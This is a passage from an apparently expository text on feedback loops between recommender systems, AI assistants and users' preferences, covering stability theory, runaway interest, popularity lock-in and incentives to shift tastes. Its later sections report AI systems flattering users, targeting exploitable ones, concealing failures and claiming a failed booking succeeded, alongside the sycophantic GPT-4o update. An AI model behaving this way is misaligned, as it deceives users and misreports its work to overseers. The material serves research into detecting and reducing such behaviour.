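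Developers could try to lower εβ/γ below 1 by adding a penalty to the loss that increases its curvature, γ. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this may also remove the meaningful stable points. With a very strong penalty, the model would barely change whatever people did, so retraining would settle, but on a model that had learned very little.

Farina and Perdomo avoid both obstacles by letting the system keep many models and pick one at random for each prediction. Such a mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces.

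Farina and Perdomo use a no-regret learner, a training method whose average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. The gap between the two losses is the average regret. They prove that picking at random, with equal chances, from all the models the learner has produced is stable to within that regret, however people respond. The proof works because no-regret methods succeed even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data. People's reactions to a prediction can't make learning harder than such an opponent would, and chance variation averages out over many rounds.

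Retraining on all past data, rather than only on the latest round, can be a no-regret method. On the road with the cutoff, it produces forecasts of 1, 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.43, which approach one half. But the road is still empty one day and full the next, so every forecast is wrong by about half of all drivers. The forecasts count as stable because no fixed forecast would have done better on a record of half empty days and half full ones.

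Farina and Perdomo's result is an advance because it covers situations that the older theory handled badly, but it guarantees less than the word "stable" suggests. When several services influence the same people, an earlier convergence result required the square root of the sum of their squared εβ/γ values to be below 1. Four services with a value of 0.5 each fail that test, whereas Farina and Perdomo's result holds for any number of services if they all use no-regret methods.

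The original theory assumes that releasing the same model twice produces the same data, which is doubtful for a music service whose listeners have followed its playlists for years. Farina and Perdomo also allow the response to depend on every earlier model, but then they prove only that the sequence of models does about as well as the best fixed model on the same data. Listeners' tastes may keep drifting even when this guarantee holds.

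### The cost of each release

Every round of retraining requires a company to release a model and wait for people to react. Farina and Perdomo (2026) write in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that a large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release only a few dozen models a year. Their earlier method needs at least roughly ten times as many releases to make a mixture ten times more stable. Their new method needs only a fixed number of extra releases for each further tenfold improvement.

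That number is proportional to the number of parameters, and Farina and Perdomo prove that when the required precision is high, no method can do much better in the worst case. This is discouraging for recommenders with millions of parameters. Farina and Perdomo's guarantees also require a convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl with no separate dips. Neural networks generally don't have such a loss. They give an example of a non-convex loss for which no mixture comes close to being stable.

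If εβ/γ is at most 1, a company can avoid randomising, because averaging the parameters of the models in this kind of mixture gives a single stable model. This works even when εβ/γ is exactly 1, where ordinary retraining can fail. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a simpler choice between releasing a model after every small update and gathering more data first. Frequent releases work well when the model's influence is weak, but when it is stronger, releasing less often and training more in between reaches a stable point faster.

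### Keeping the ranking when the numbers run away

Hardt offers a more optimistic account of strong influence. Suppose that, without promotion, people would watch one video for 4 minutes and another for 2. The platform displays a video more prominently when it predicts longer viewing, so each predicted minute adds 1.5 minutes of actual viewing. If the predictions start at zero, successive rounds of retraining raise them to 4, 10 and 19 minutes for the first video and 2, 5 and 9.5 for the second, and both keep growing.

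Hardt adds a penalty for large predictions. If it halves each new prediction, the two settle at 8 and 4 minutes:

(4 + 1.5 × 8) / 2 = 8 and (2 + 1.5 × 4) / 2 = 4

People now watch for 16 and 8 minutes, so both predictions are far too low. But the first video still ranks above the second, by the same ratio as without promotion, which may be enough for a platform that uses predictions only to rank videos. Hardt concludes that even if clicks depended 90% on display ranking and 10% on quality, repeated retraining would eventually settle on quality.

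That conclusion depends on the platform's influence being the same for every video. Suppose each predicted minute adds 0.5 minutes for the first video and 0.8 for the second, perhaps because the second has a more tempting thumbnail. Both predictions now settle without a penalty, the first at 4 / (1 − 0.5) = 8 minutes and the second at 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10. The worse video ranks first, even though both predictions are exactly right. Hardt's formulas allow for unequal influence and show that the stable predictions need not then be proportional to quality. Influence probably varies in practice. Zielnicki and colleagues found that Netflix's recommendations had a larger effect on the people the system chose for them than on the average user.

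### Why stable does not mean optimal

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest average loss on the data that it brings about. One might expect the guitar assistant's prediction of 60% to be optimal, since it is exactly right. With the squared loss, its average loss is

0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24

If the assistant predicted 100% instead, 80% of learners would ask (0.30 + 0.5 × 1.00). The prediction would be perfect for those 80% and completely wrong for the other 20%, giving an average loss of 0.20, the lowest possible. This false prediction has a lower loss than the accurate prediction of 60% because it makes the learners more alike and so easier to predict. Retraining would move away from this optimum, since developers who saw that 80% had asked would lower the prediction to 80%, then to 70%, and eventually back to 60%.

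Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways to lower the loss. Learning means fitting people as they are, and steering means moving them to where they are easier to predict. If 60% of learners ask, a prediction of 100% would have a loss of 0.40, which makes it a poor choice for learning, but steering then lowers the loss to 0.20. How much a company can gain from steering depends on its "performative power", their term for how far it could shift people's behaviour, on average, by changing its system, and a company with no such power can only learn.

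When influence is weak, stable and optimal models are close together. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change per unit change in the data. For the guitar assistant, L is 1 and the limit is 0.5, or 50 percentage points. The actual gap is 40 points, between a stable prediction of 60% and an optimal one of 100%. If influence were 0.05 instead of 0.5, the limit would be 5 points, and the stable and optimal predictions would be 31.6% and 30.6%. When influence is strong, Farina and Perdomo note, a stable model can have the highest possible loss on the data it brings about.

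Developers can check whether a model is stable by retraining it on current data and seeing whether it changes. Checking that it is optimal is much harder. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers would have to know how every other model would perform on the data that would result from using it. The data from a stable model contain no sign that a better model exists, which is why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers.

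### Why neither means good for users

The loss measures only prediction errors. Perdomo and colleagues describe a bank that charges an applicant more interest because it predicts a high risk of default. The higher payments make default more likely, which helps confirm the prediction. A model could be stable because of this effect, and could even come closer to optimal by making defaults more predictable, but the borrower would be worse off either way. To account for the borrower's interests, the bank would have to measure them and include them in its objective.

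Two equally accurate models can have very different consequences for users. Suppose the guitar assistant suggests electric guitars only if it predicts that at least half of learners will ask about them. Without the suggestion 30% ask, and with it 70% do. Predictions of 30% and 70% are then both stable and exactly right, and both have an average loss of 0.21. The loss does not depend on whether the extra 40 learners in every 100 are better off for asking, and retraining will never move the assistant from one prediction to the other. The assistant will settle at 30% if the developers' first guess is 45%, and at 70% if it is 55%.

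## When tastes and popularity run away

When the guitar assistant used a cutoff, the developers' first guess determined whether 30% or 70% of learners ended up asking about electric guitars. The starting point can also determine the outcome without a cutoff, because small early differences in taste or popularity can grow to an extreme if behaviour responds strongly enough to predictions.

### A tipping point

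Suppose electric guitars become more appealing as more learners take them up, because there are more people to play with. The assistant's prediction might then affect the next round by more than one point for each point:

next share = 1.5 × predicted share − 0.2

The share can't fall below 0 or rise above 1. The table shows what happens from two starting predictions.

| Round | Start at 45% | Start at 35% |
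|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 32.5% |
| 2 | 51.3% | 28.8% |
| 3 | 56.9% | 23.1% |
| 4 | 65.3% | 14.7% |
| 5 | 78.0% | 2.0% |
| 6 | 97.0% | 0% |
| 7 | 100% | 0% |

A prediction of exactly 40% would reproduce itself, but every round multiplies any distance from 40% by 1.5, so 40% is a tipping point. Because the influence strength is above 1, the earlier guarantee of a single stable point doesn't apply, and retraining settles at either 0 or 100%. Luck in the first sample can decide which. If 40% of all learners were interested, a first sample of 100 would still contain 45 or more interested learners nearly one time in five.

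Recommending something more forcefully can create a tipping point that wasn't there before. Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, model a group whose opinions run from −1 to 1 and who all keep receiving the same recommendation, u. People combine their neighbours' opinions with the recommendation, but they discount a recommendation that is far from their own opinion x, multiplying it by

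e^(−α(u − x)²)

In the paper's main example, where α is 4, a group that starts at 0 follows a recommendation of 0.7 all the way to 0.7. If the recommendation is 0.9, the same group stops at about 0.05, because the recommendation is too far from its members' opinions. Only a group that starts above roughly 0.55 follows it to 0.9. This dependence on the starting opinion appears once the recommendation passes 0.78. Nobody has tested this model on real people. In the model, a rejected recommendation pulls opinions towards 0 instead of leaving them unchanged, which partly explains why the group ends up so close to 0.

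### Interest that grows with each click

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied runaway interest in a single user. The user's interest in item a at step t is a number, μ_t(a), which is positive if the user likes the item and negative if not. To measure how far the user has moved from their starting interests, the researchers square the change in interest for each item, add up the squares and take the square root, written ‖μ_t − μ_0‖. They define two kinds of runaway interest:

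- Interest is weakly degenerate if this distance passes every limit sooner or later, even if it sometimes comes back (lim sup ‖μ_t − μ_0‖ = ∞).
- Interest is strongly degenerate if the distance passes every limit and stays beyond it (lim ‖μ_t − μ_0‖ = ∞).

They then ask what happens to interest in an item that the system never stops showing. Weak degeneracy follows if each showing has some chance of raising interest when it is above a certain level, and some chance of lowering it when it is below that level. This condition is mild. It holds even if a coin toss decides whether each showing raises or lowers interest, in which case interest eventually wanders past any limit without reinforcement.

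Strong degeneracy is closer to what people usually mean by a feedback loop. It requires that interest never change by more than some maximum in a single step. On average, interest must also rise by at least a fixed amount per showing once it is high enough, and fall by at least a fixed amount once it is low enough.

In the simulation, the user clicks on an item with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), which is 50% when interest is 0 and 73% when it is 1. Each item has its own step size, δ. A click adds δ to the user's interest, and ignoring the item subtracts δ. If p is the chance of a click, the average change is

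δp − δ(1 − p) = δ(2p − 1)

When an item's δ is 0.01, an interest of 1 rises by about 0.0046 per showing and an interest of −1 falls by the same amount, so 0 is a tipping point.

Jiang and colleagues gave the user random interests between −1 and 1 in 100 items. A recommender showed five items at each of 5,000 steps, and the researchers averaged the results over 30 runs. They compared five recommenders, listed here from the fastest to the slowest at driving interest away from its starting point:

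1. One knew every item's step size and always showed the five largest.
2. One knew the user's current interests exactly and showed the top five.
3. Thompson sampling, a standard method, learned from clicks while still trying items it was unsure about.
4. UCB, another standard method, did the same but tried every new item before repeating any.
5. One chose at random.

More accurate recommenders therefore drove interest to extremes faster. Under every recommender except the random one, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the five items that clicks reinforced most.

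The researchers drew the step sizes from between −0.01 and 0.01, so a click lowered interest in about half the items, much as boredom would. Under their own rule, interest in these items tends back towards 0, although they write that interest in every item must run to an extreme. This makes the narrowing more striking, because the recommenders picked out the interests that would run to extremes when the user had plenty that would have stayed moderate.

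### Why exploration only slows this down

Exploration means showing items other than those the system currently rates highest. This spreads the showings over more items, so interest in the self-reinforcing ones grows more slowly. But it keeps growing, because even a recommender that chooses five of 100 items at random shows each one about 250 times in 5,000 steps, and never stops showing any of them.

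A little exploration can even make interest run away faster, as Jiang and colleagues found when they added a small amount of random noise to the rankings of the recommender that knew the user's interests. Without noise, this recommender kept showing the items the user had liked at the start. The noise sometimes led it to show items whose appeal grew faster, and these then rose to the top. More noise slowed the process again.

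To rule out runaway interest, a system would have to stop showing each item after some number of times, which requires a steady supply of new items. Showing five items at each of 5,000 steps makes 25,000 showings. If the limit is 20 showings per item, the system needs at least 1,250 items by then, and 2,500 by step 10,000. Whatever the limit, the pool has to grow at least linearly with time, or some item will eventually exceed the limit.

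A growing pool of items helps limit extreme interest only if the system recommends the new items. In simulations of 10,000 steps, the two recommenders with perfect knowledge drove interest to extremes even when five new items arrived at every step, because they kept recommending the same items. Thompson sampling no longer did so at that rate. Random choice and UCB seemed to stop even when the pool grew only from 100 items to 600, although UCB's curve was still rising slowly. With random choice, the limit on how often items are shown would eventually fail at this slower rate, so 10,000 steps may have been too few to show it.

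What counts as a new item also matters. Jiang and colleagues allow an "item" to be a whole category. A video site may add thousands of videos a day, but if the user's interest is in conspiracy theories, another video about them does not count as a new item. The number of categories grows much more slowly than the number of videos.

Randomness in the user's own behaviour does not reliably stop interest from growing either. Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, modelled the same kind of user but made an item's appeal vary randomly from day to day. If these variations cancel out on average, interest still grows without limit once the system has settled on a fixed set of items. In the simulations, even very large variations only slowed the growth.

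Sudden losses of interest do impose a limit. People may satisfy an interest, forget it or find a competing one. Suppose that at each step there is a probability q that interest starts afresh. With an average step size of 0.005, the paper's formula limits the average interest that builds up to

0.005 × (1/q − 1)

If interest restarts once in 100 steps on average, the limit is about 0.5, and a user at that level clicks 62% of the time. If it restarts once in 1,000 steps, the limit is about 5, and the user clicks more than 99% of the time. Bounded interest can therefore still be close to an obsession. Nobody has measured how often real users' interests restart.

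### Preference amplification

In the model of Jiang and colleagues, enjoying one thriller does not affect a person's interest in another, but collaborative filtering depends on such connections. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021), a study from Facebook and Harvard, therefore describes each user and each item by a list of features, so that a change in taste for one item carries over to similar ones. As in the beer and film recommender, multiplying the user's list by the item's list gives a score. The system converts this score into a predicted chance that the user will like the item, using the formula given above for clicks.

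The key assumption is that users like an item a bit more than the system predicts if its score is positive, and a bit less if it is negative. The gap is largest for moderate scores and shrinks as opinions become firm. For a score of 0.5, for example, the system predicts a 62% chance that the user will like the item, but a moderately impressionable user would like it 79% of the time. The system raises the score to fit, and the user's chance of liking the item then exceeds the new prediction too.

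Kalimeris and colleagues proved that, as long as the items are varied enough, this process can stop only if the user has no preferences, so that every score is 0. From any other start, the user's preferences grow stronger with every update. The researchers leave open how quickly this happens. Growth probably slows a great deal, since the gap shrinks as opinions become firm.

Links between items also help a recommender find rare content. In one simulation, the user leaned towards a type of problematic content that made up between 0.1% and 1% of 100,000 items. The chance that the system would recommend it kept rising in every case, because liking ordinary items with similar features moved the user's scores towards the rare ones.

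The model's account of cause and effect is questionable. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* that it makes the user's true preferences depend directly on the system's estimate of them. If the system wrongly concluded that someone liked horror films, that person would start to like them more than the system expected, whether or not they had enjoyed one.

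Facebook also ran an experiment on its video recommender, with people who had seen many videos with borderline nudity, which broke no rules. These videos had made up more than 25% of what they saw over a week. The researchers cut the scores of such videos to a tenth for a treatment group of 37,000. Over three weeks, this group saw progressively fewer of them than an equally large control group, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

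This shows that a platform can reduce such exposure without losing engagement. It is much weaker evidence that preferences had grown. If repeated exposure had made people want these videos more, we might expect engagement to fall when the videos became scarce. The increase in engagement fits at least as well with a system that had been recommending videos based on passing curiosity rather than a lasting taste. Facebook's summary of the research includes both possibilities, that a system amplifies interactions that don't reflect true preferences and that the preferences themselves drift. The experiment can't separate the two because it measured exposure and engagement, not preferences.

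### When popularity feeds on itself

Popularity can run away even if nobody's tastes change. Urn models, which treat each past choice as a coloured ball in an urn, help to explain when an early lead, like those in the Music Lab experiments, will last. Suppose two products have had k₁ and k₂ customers so far. The next customer picks the first with probability

k₁^β / (k₁^β + k₂^β)

where the power β sets how strongly past choices count. Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, give a thorough account of what happens in the long run. The table takes two equally attractive products with 12 and 8 customers.

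| Power | Chance that the next customer picks the leader | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.46 / (3.46 + 2.83) = 55% | The products end with equal shares, whatever the start |
| 1 | 12 / (12 + 8) = 60% | Both keep a share, and chance decides how large |
| 2 | 144 / (144 + 64) = 69% | One product eventually gets every new customer |

The leader starts with 60% of the customers. With a power of 0.5, it attracts only 55% of new ones, so its share tends to shrink. With a power of 2, it attracts 69%, so its share tends to grow.

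With a power of 1, the leader's chance of winning the next customer equals its current share, so that share has no tendency to rise or fall. It moves by luck at first, then settles because each new customer changes it less as the total grows. Starting with 12 customers against 8, the leader's final share is usually within about 11 percentage points of 60%. If each starts with one customer, every final share between 0 and 100% is equally likely.

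Early customers matter even more when the power is 2. A formula that Gottfried and Grosskinsky quote gives the product with 12 customers about a 94% chance of taking over the market. If the products have 120 and 80 customers instead, the one with 120 is practically certain to win. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* credits the economist Brian Arthur with using such urns to explain lock-in, in which one option comes to dominate and later evidence no longer displaces it. He studied competing technologies, one of which could win without being better than the other.

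When one product is better, the power determines whether quality or history decides the outcome. If the better product is 1.5 times as attractive, it would get 60% of customers if they ignored one another. With a power of 0.5, social influence raises its eventual share to 69%, even if it starts far behind. With a power above 1, the worse product can win if it gets a good enough start. *Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias* (2015), which studies a model of the Music Lab market, similarly finds that several products survive when the power is between 0 and 1 and the display order stays fixed. It also cites a result that, with a power of 1, the best product takes the whole market if the site ranks products by their expected performance.

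Social influence can also produce a lasting leader without a monopoly. Suppose each new customer asks three earlier ones which of two products they bought, then picks the majority's choice with probability p and the other product otherwise. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025), a review, gives 5/6 as the threshold for p. Below it, the products end up with equal shares, but above it an even split is unstable and one product takes a lasting lead. If p is 90%, the leader settles at about 85% of the market, and early luck determines which product that is.

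It is hard to say which case real websites fall into. *Preferential Attachment in Online Networks* (2013) estimated the power for many online networks from how much faster well-connected members gained new links. The power was below 1 in most of them, including the rating and social networks, but above 1 in some other kinds. This suggests that permanent monopolies are not the usual result. But the estimates come from observed growth, which also reflects quality. A good film attracts many viewers early and goes on attracting them, which looks like social influence even if nobody sees how many people have watched it. Popularity may therefore have a weaker effect than the measured power implies.

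### Boredom and limits

Curmei and colleagues criticise the two models of runaway interest, arguing that nobody's interest in a type of content is unlimited. Jiang and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. Their results also hold if interest has a maximum, in which case "degenerate" means that interest gets arbitrarily close to an end of the scale. The models are therefore plausible only if someone could end up clicking on one kind of item practically every time. Curmei and colleagues doubt that too, and propose models based on three effects from psychology.

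The first is mere exposure, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. In one cited experiment, each additional view of an unfamiliar product design raised its rating by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. In the model, each showing moves a person's taste a fixed fraction of the way towards the item. At 10% per showing, about a third of the original distance remains after ten showings. Taste stays bounded because it can't overshoot the item, but it can still become less varied. A recommender that always shows the highest-scoring item draws the user's taste to that one item and keeps it there.

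The second effect depends on surprise. People come to like content more when it is better than they expected and less when it is worse. In simulations, this produced cycles. A user's interest in an item grew until their expectations caught up, then the item began to disappoint them, they lost interest, and another item took its place. The researchers knew of no psychological evidence for such cycles, so they presented them as a prediction to test.

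The third is hedonic adaptation, in which people's enjoyment returns to its usual level. In one experiment, people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points on a 100-point scale between ten seconds and one minute into it. In the model, each person's taste drifts back towards their own baseline whatever the system recommends.

A pull back towards a user's original tastes can let the loop settle. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) shares two authors with Facebook's 2021 analysis. In its model, each choice draws the user towards the chosen item, but the user's "inherent" preferences keep some weight. The paper identifies conditions under which the user's tastes stop moving. The earlier conclusion that no stable point exists therefore depends heavily on leaving out any such pull.

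Users can also resist on purpose. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) model someone whose opinion after each click is a weighted average of their original opinion, their latest opinion and the recommended content. With weights of 30%, 20% and 50%, someone who starts at −1, is shown only content at +1 and clicks on all of it ends up at 0.25, on the other side of the issue but well short of the extreme. If they gradually stop clicking, they return to −1. If they cut back only when they notice they have moved too far, they stay within a tolerance they choose.

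These results are encouraging, but the model assumes that a person who stops clicking drifts back to their original opinion. This may not always happen, given the X users who kept their new opinions without the algorithm. People would also have to notice a gradual change in themselves, which is difficult.

### Users who leave

A user who gets bored or annoyed may leave the service. The system then stops influencing that user, but the loop can grow stronger for everyone else because the system no longer learns from the user who left.

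*Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) models a service with mainstream and niche users whose tastes never change. People visit more often when the recommender serves them well and less often when it doesn't. The recommender keeps adjusting to whoever visits. When the two groups are hard to tell apart and the mainstream group's share of all users is above a threshold, niche users visit less, so the recommender learns less about them, serves them worse and eventually loses them all.

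The threshold moves as people's habits change, so an early trend can mislead. In one example, mainstream and niche users each made up 50% of the total, and the threshold started at 53%. Both groups began to visit more often, but mainstream users' visits increased faster, which lowered the threshold to 49%, just below their share. The trend then reversed, and the niche users left. A company that checked only the early data would have concluded that both groups were happy.

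The researchers, some of whom work at Amazon Music, also analysed about 410 million interactions on a commercial music service. Nearly half of the listeners who mostly played niche music stopped using the service for at least 30 days, compared with a quarter of those who mostly played popular music. This fits the model but does not confirm it, because niche listeners might have left for other reasons, such as a limited catalogue. Whatever their reasons, the remaining users' tastes would look more mainstream on average, even if no individual's taste had changed.

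The risk of losing users also complicates the advice to keep exploring. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) argues that each user has a limit beyond which more unfamiliar items bring no benefit, and that developers often miss it because they increase exploration until average results fall. Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences*, find that when unsatisfactory recommendations may drive people away, the best policy explores only for a limited time. Their recommender explores to identify the user's type, so there is little reason to continue once the type is known. If repeated showings narrow a person's tastes, stopping has a further drawback, which a company would have to weigh against the users it might lose by continuing.

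## When a system gains by changing preferences

Most of the recommenders in the models of runaway interest changed people's tastes as a side effect. They showed each user what that user seemed to like best at the time, without accounting for how this would affect the user's tastes later. Training can also reward the change itself, if a system scores higher with people whose tastes have moved. Such a system will tend to get better at changing preferences as its training improves, whereas a side effect may shift tastes in any direction.

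### A two-lesson example

Suppose 100 learners like folk music, and the guitar assistant recommends two lessons to each of them, one after the other. If it recommends folk both times, 50 learners open each lesson. If it starts with blues, only 30 open the first lesson, but the preview gives all 100 a taste for blues, and 90 open a second blues lesson.

| First recommendation | Learners who open the first lesson | Learners who open the second | Total |
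|---|---|---|---|
| Folk | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Blues | 30 | 90 | 120 |

An assistant trained to maximise the total will start with blues, because that makes learners easier to please. This can happen even if its developers don't mention tastes in the objective. An assistant trained to maximise only the next opening will start with folk, because the 90 later openings don't count towards its score for the first choice.

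The second assistant can still change tastes by accident. Suppose it could also offer a one-minute clip of a famous riff. The clip attracts 60 learners but leaves them impatient with full lessons, so only 30 open the next lesson. The total is 90, so an assistant that looks ahead avoids the clip. The shortsighted assistant chooses it because 60 is more than 50, and loses openings later.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse such cases in general. They say that a system influences someone if the person's preferences would have developed differently had the system done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every best strategy under it has this effect. The definition covers both the clip and the blues lesson, because it applies whether the system gains from the change in taste or merely causes it.

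Changing users' preferences often lowers a system's score at first, so whether the system gains overall depends on how far ahead it plans. If the new blues fans opened 55 lessons in every 100 instead of 90, the assistant would lose 20 openings on the first lesson and gain five on each later one. It would break even after four later lessons and be ahead from the fifth. Carroll and colleagues proved a general version of this for a simple case with two possible sets of preferences and a change that can't be reversed. In that case, if the change raises the long-run average score at all, a system that plans far enough ahead does best by causing it.

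A shorter horizon removes that incentive, but the system then misses delayed harms like those of the clip. According to the same paper, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Developers therefore can't remove every incentive to influence users just by choosing the right horizon.

### Shortsighted systems that learn to invest

Keeping a system shortsighted is also harder than it sounds. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied programs that can improve their scores by changing the data they will face later. In their terms, an incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the score, and hidden if the program would still not learn that behaviour. A change in the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even if the scoring rule stays the same.

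The researchers built two simple tests. In one, a program predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so it should predict zero for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first becomes easier to predict in the next round. In the other, a program can "cooperate", which loses it half a point now and earns it a full point in the next round. They trained this program to maximize only its score in the current round, so it should never cooperate.

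Programs trained with ordinary methods almost always passed the test. Many failed when the researchers added population-based training, which runs several copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A copy that had cooperated in the previous round had the extra point when the copies were compared, so it was more likely to survive. This selection favoured copies that invested in the future, even though each copy's own training ignored it. A company might do something similar by hand if it tried several shortsighted recommenders and kept the one with the most active users after a month.

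The effect can also arise without selection among copies. A shortsighted form of Q-learning, another standard method, kept cooperating in three of five runs. It tended to repeat its last action, so it often cooperated again just as an earlier act of cooperation was paying off, and it wrongly credited the reward to the later act.

The researchers also simulated a news recommender. Population-based training made its predictions accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Among equally accurate recommenders, those with population-based training caused larger shifts when accuracy was above 60% and smaller shifts when it was below. In this simulation, showing an article always raised interest in its topic, so the result shows that a training method can speed up a shift, but not how easily real readers' interests move.

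Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving each program to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any later reward from its actions would go to another program. This worked well in the two simple tests but not for the news recommender.

### Estimating the shift before release

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, take a different approach, which lets the system look ahead but charges it for moving people. An earlier short version, *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), had argued that making recommenders shortsighted limits what they can do and still allows unwanted shifts. The method has four steps:

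1. Train a model of users on past records of what they saw and chose, so that it estimates their preferences and predicts their next choices.
2. Let a proposed recommender interact with the simulated users, and follow how their preferences change.
3. Compare these preferences with ones that seem fairly safe. The researchers used each user's initial preferences and those the user would have developed with a recommender that picked items at random.
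4. If the differences look worrying, retrain the recommender with a penalty for them.

The table shows how much users valued the items they chose, judged by three sets of preferences. The recommender with the penalty maximised the sum of all three measures.

| Preferences used as the standard | Maximises long-term engagement | Maximises the next response | Long-term, with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
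| Users' preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.71 | 5.28 |
| Users' initial preferences | −0.08 | 1.99 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | −1.09 | 2.01 | 4.57 |

The recommender that looked ahead without a penalty scored highest by users' preferences at the time, largely because it had shifted those preferences in ways that made users easier to engage. The same choices had a slightly negative value by users' initial preferences. The shortsighted recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, but less far.

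The third recommender predictably did well on the measures it was trained to maximise. The loss of engagement caused by the penalty is more informative. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a 30% loss that Carroll and colleagues call slight but that few companies would accept without pressure. Compared with the shortsighted recommender, the loss was only 8%.

For these results, the researchers assumed perfect knowledge of how users' preferences change. When they instead trained the penalised recommender on a model learned from records, it scored almost as well (5.48, 5.61 and 4.43). This is encouraging, but all the users were simulated, and the researchers chose a setting in which the recommender would gain from manipulating users. The method also depends on an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, and real users' records would already reflect the influence of earlier recommenders.

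### When the target is approval

An assistant trained on people's ratings can also score well by flattering them or hiding bad news, which wins approval without necessarily changing what they want. It then exploits the people who rate it, rather than flaws in a formula like those Cursor's model exploited.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small open language models on ratings from simulated users. The models soon learned to agree with users, encourage bad decisions and conceal failures when this earned better ratings. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, a model learned to recognise and target them while behaving well with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely detected the change.

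Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so the models learned all this without planning far ahead. Filtering the training data with another AI model helped in some settings but backfired in others. One model had learned to claim that a failed booking had succeeded. When trained with the filter, it learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect. The researchers designed the simulated users to be exploitable, so the study can't show how often real people would reward such behaviour.

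Real ratings contributed to a similar problem at OpenAI. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

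In a small A/B test before the release, users seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users, which it later called the wrong decision. It has since promised to test for flattery before each release and to let such problems block a launch even when user metrics look good. OpenAI's explanation of the flattery was an early assessment and included no test of the update without the ratings signal, so it is unclear how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

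In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the problem, OpenAI attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This should discourage flattery that people tire of, just as looking ahead discourages the one-minute clip. But in the guitar example, the assistant that looked further ahead turned folk fans into blues fans. An assistant rewarded for long-term satisfaction could also gain by making people easier to satisfy.

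### How people rated conversations that might mislead them

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. An AI model classified each conversation by its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. For example, confirming an unfounded conspiracy theory could distort beliefs, and writing a complete break-up message for the user to send could distort actions. The researchers call this potential for distortion "disempowerment potential" because a single conversation rarely shows whether harm followed.

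Severe cases were rare, and Anthropic reports them in about one conversation in 1,300 for beliefs, one in 2,100 for value judgments and one in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, at one in 50 to one in 70 for each type. Users mostly asked for this kind of help, for example by asking whether they were in the wrong, and seldom pushed back on the answer.

The researchers then analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. For all three types of distortion, interactions with moderate or severe potential for it received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were below average when there were signs that a user had already acted on a distorted value judgment or taken an action at odds with their values. But users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave above-average ratings.

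The low ratings result partly from the method, since the classifier looked for expressions of regret, among other signs. People who leave ratings may also differ from other users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer to the same question. Still, if people generally noticed and disliked this kind of influence, its ratings should have been below average, but they were above average.

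A company doesn't have to train directly on such ratings. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts which answer people would prefer. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Claude wrote 3,600 test conversations, and the researchers kept the 360 most likely to draw disempowering answers. They then had Claude draft up to 32 answers to each and used the preference model to pick the best. Letting the preference model choose from more drafts neither reduced the share of disempowering answers nor raised it much.

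### Which preferences to protect

To penalise a system for changing people's preferences, developers must decide which preferences to use as the standard. The obvious candidates are those a person had at the start, those they would have had without the system, and those they endorse afterwards.

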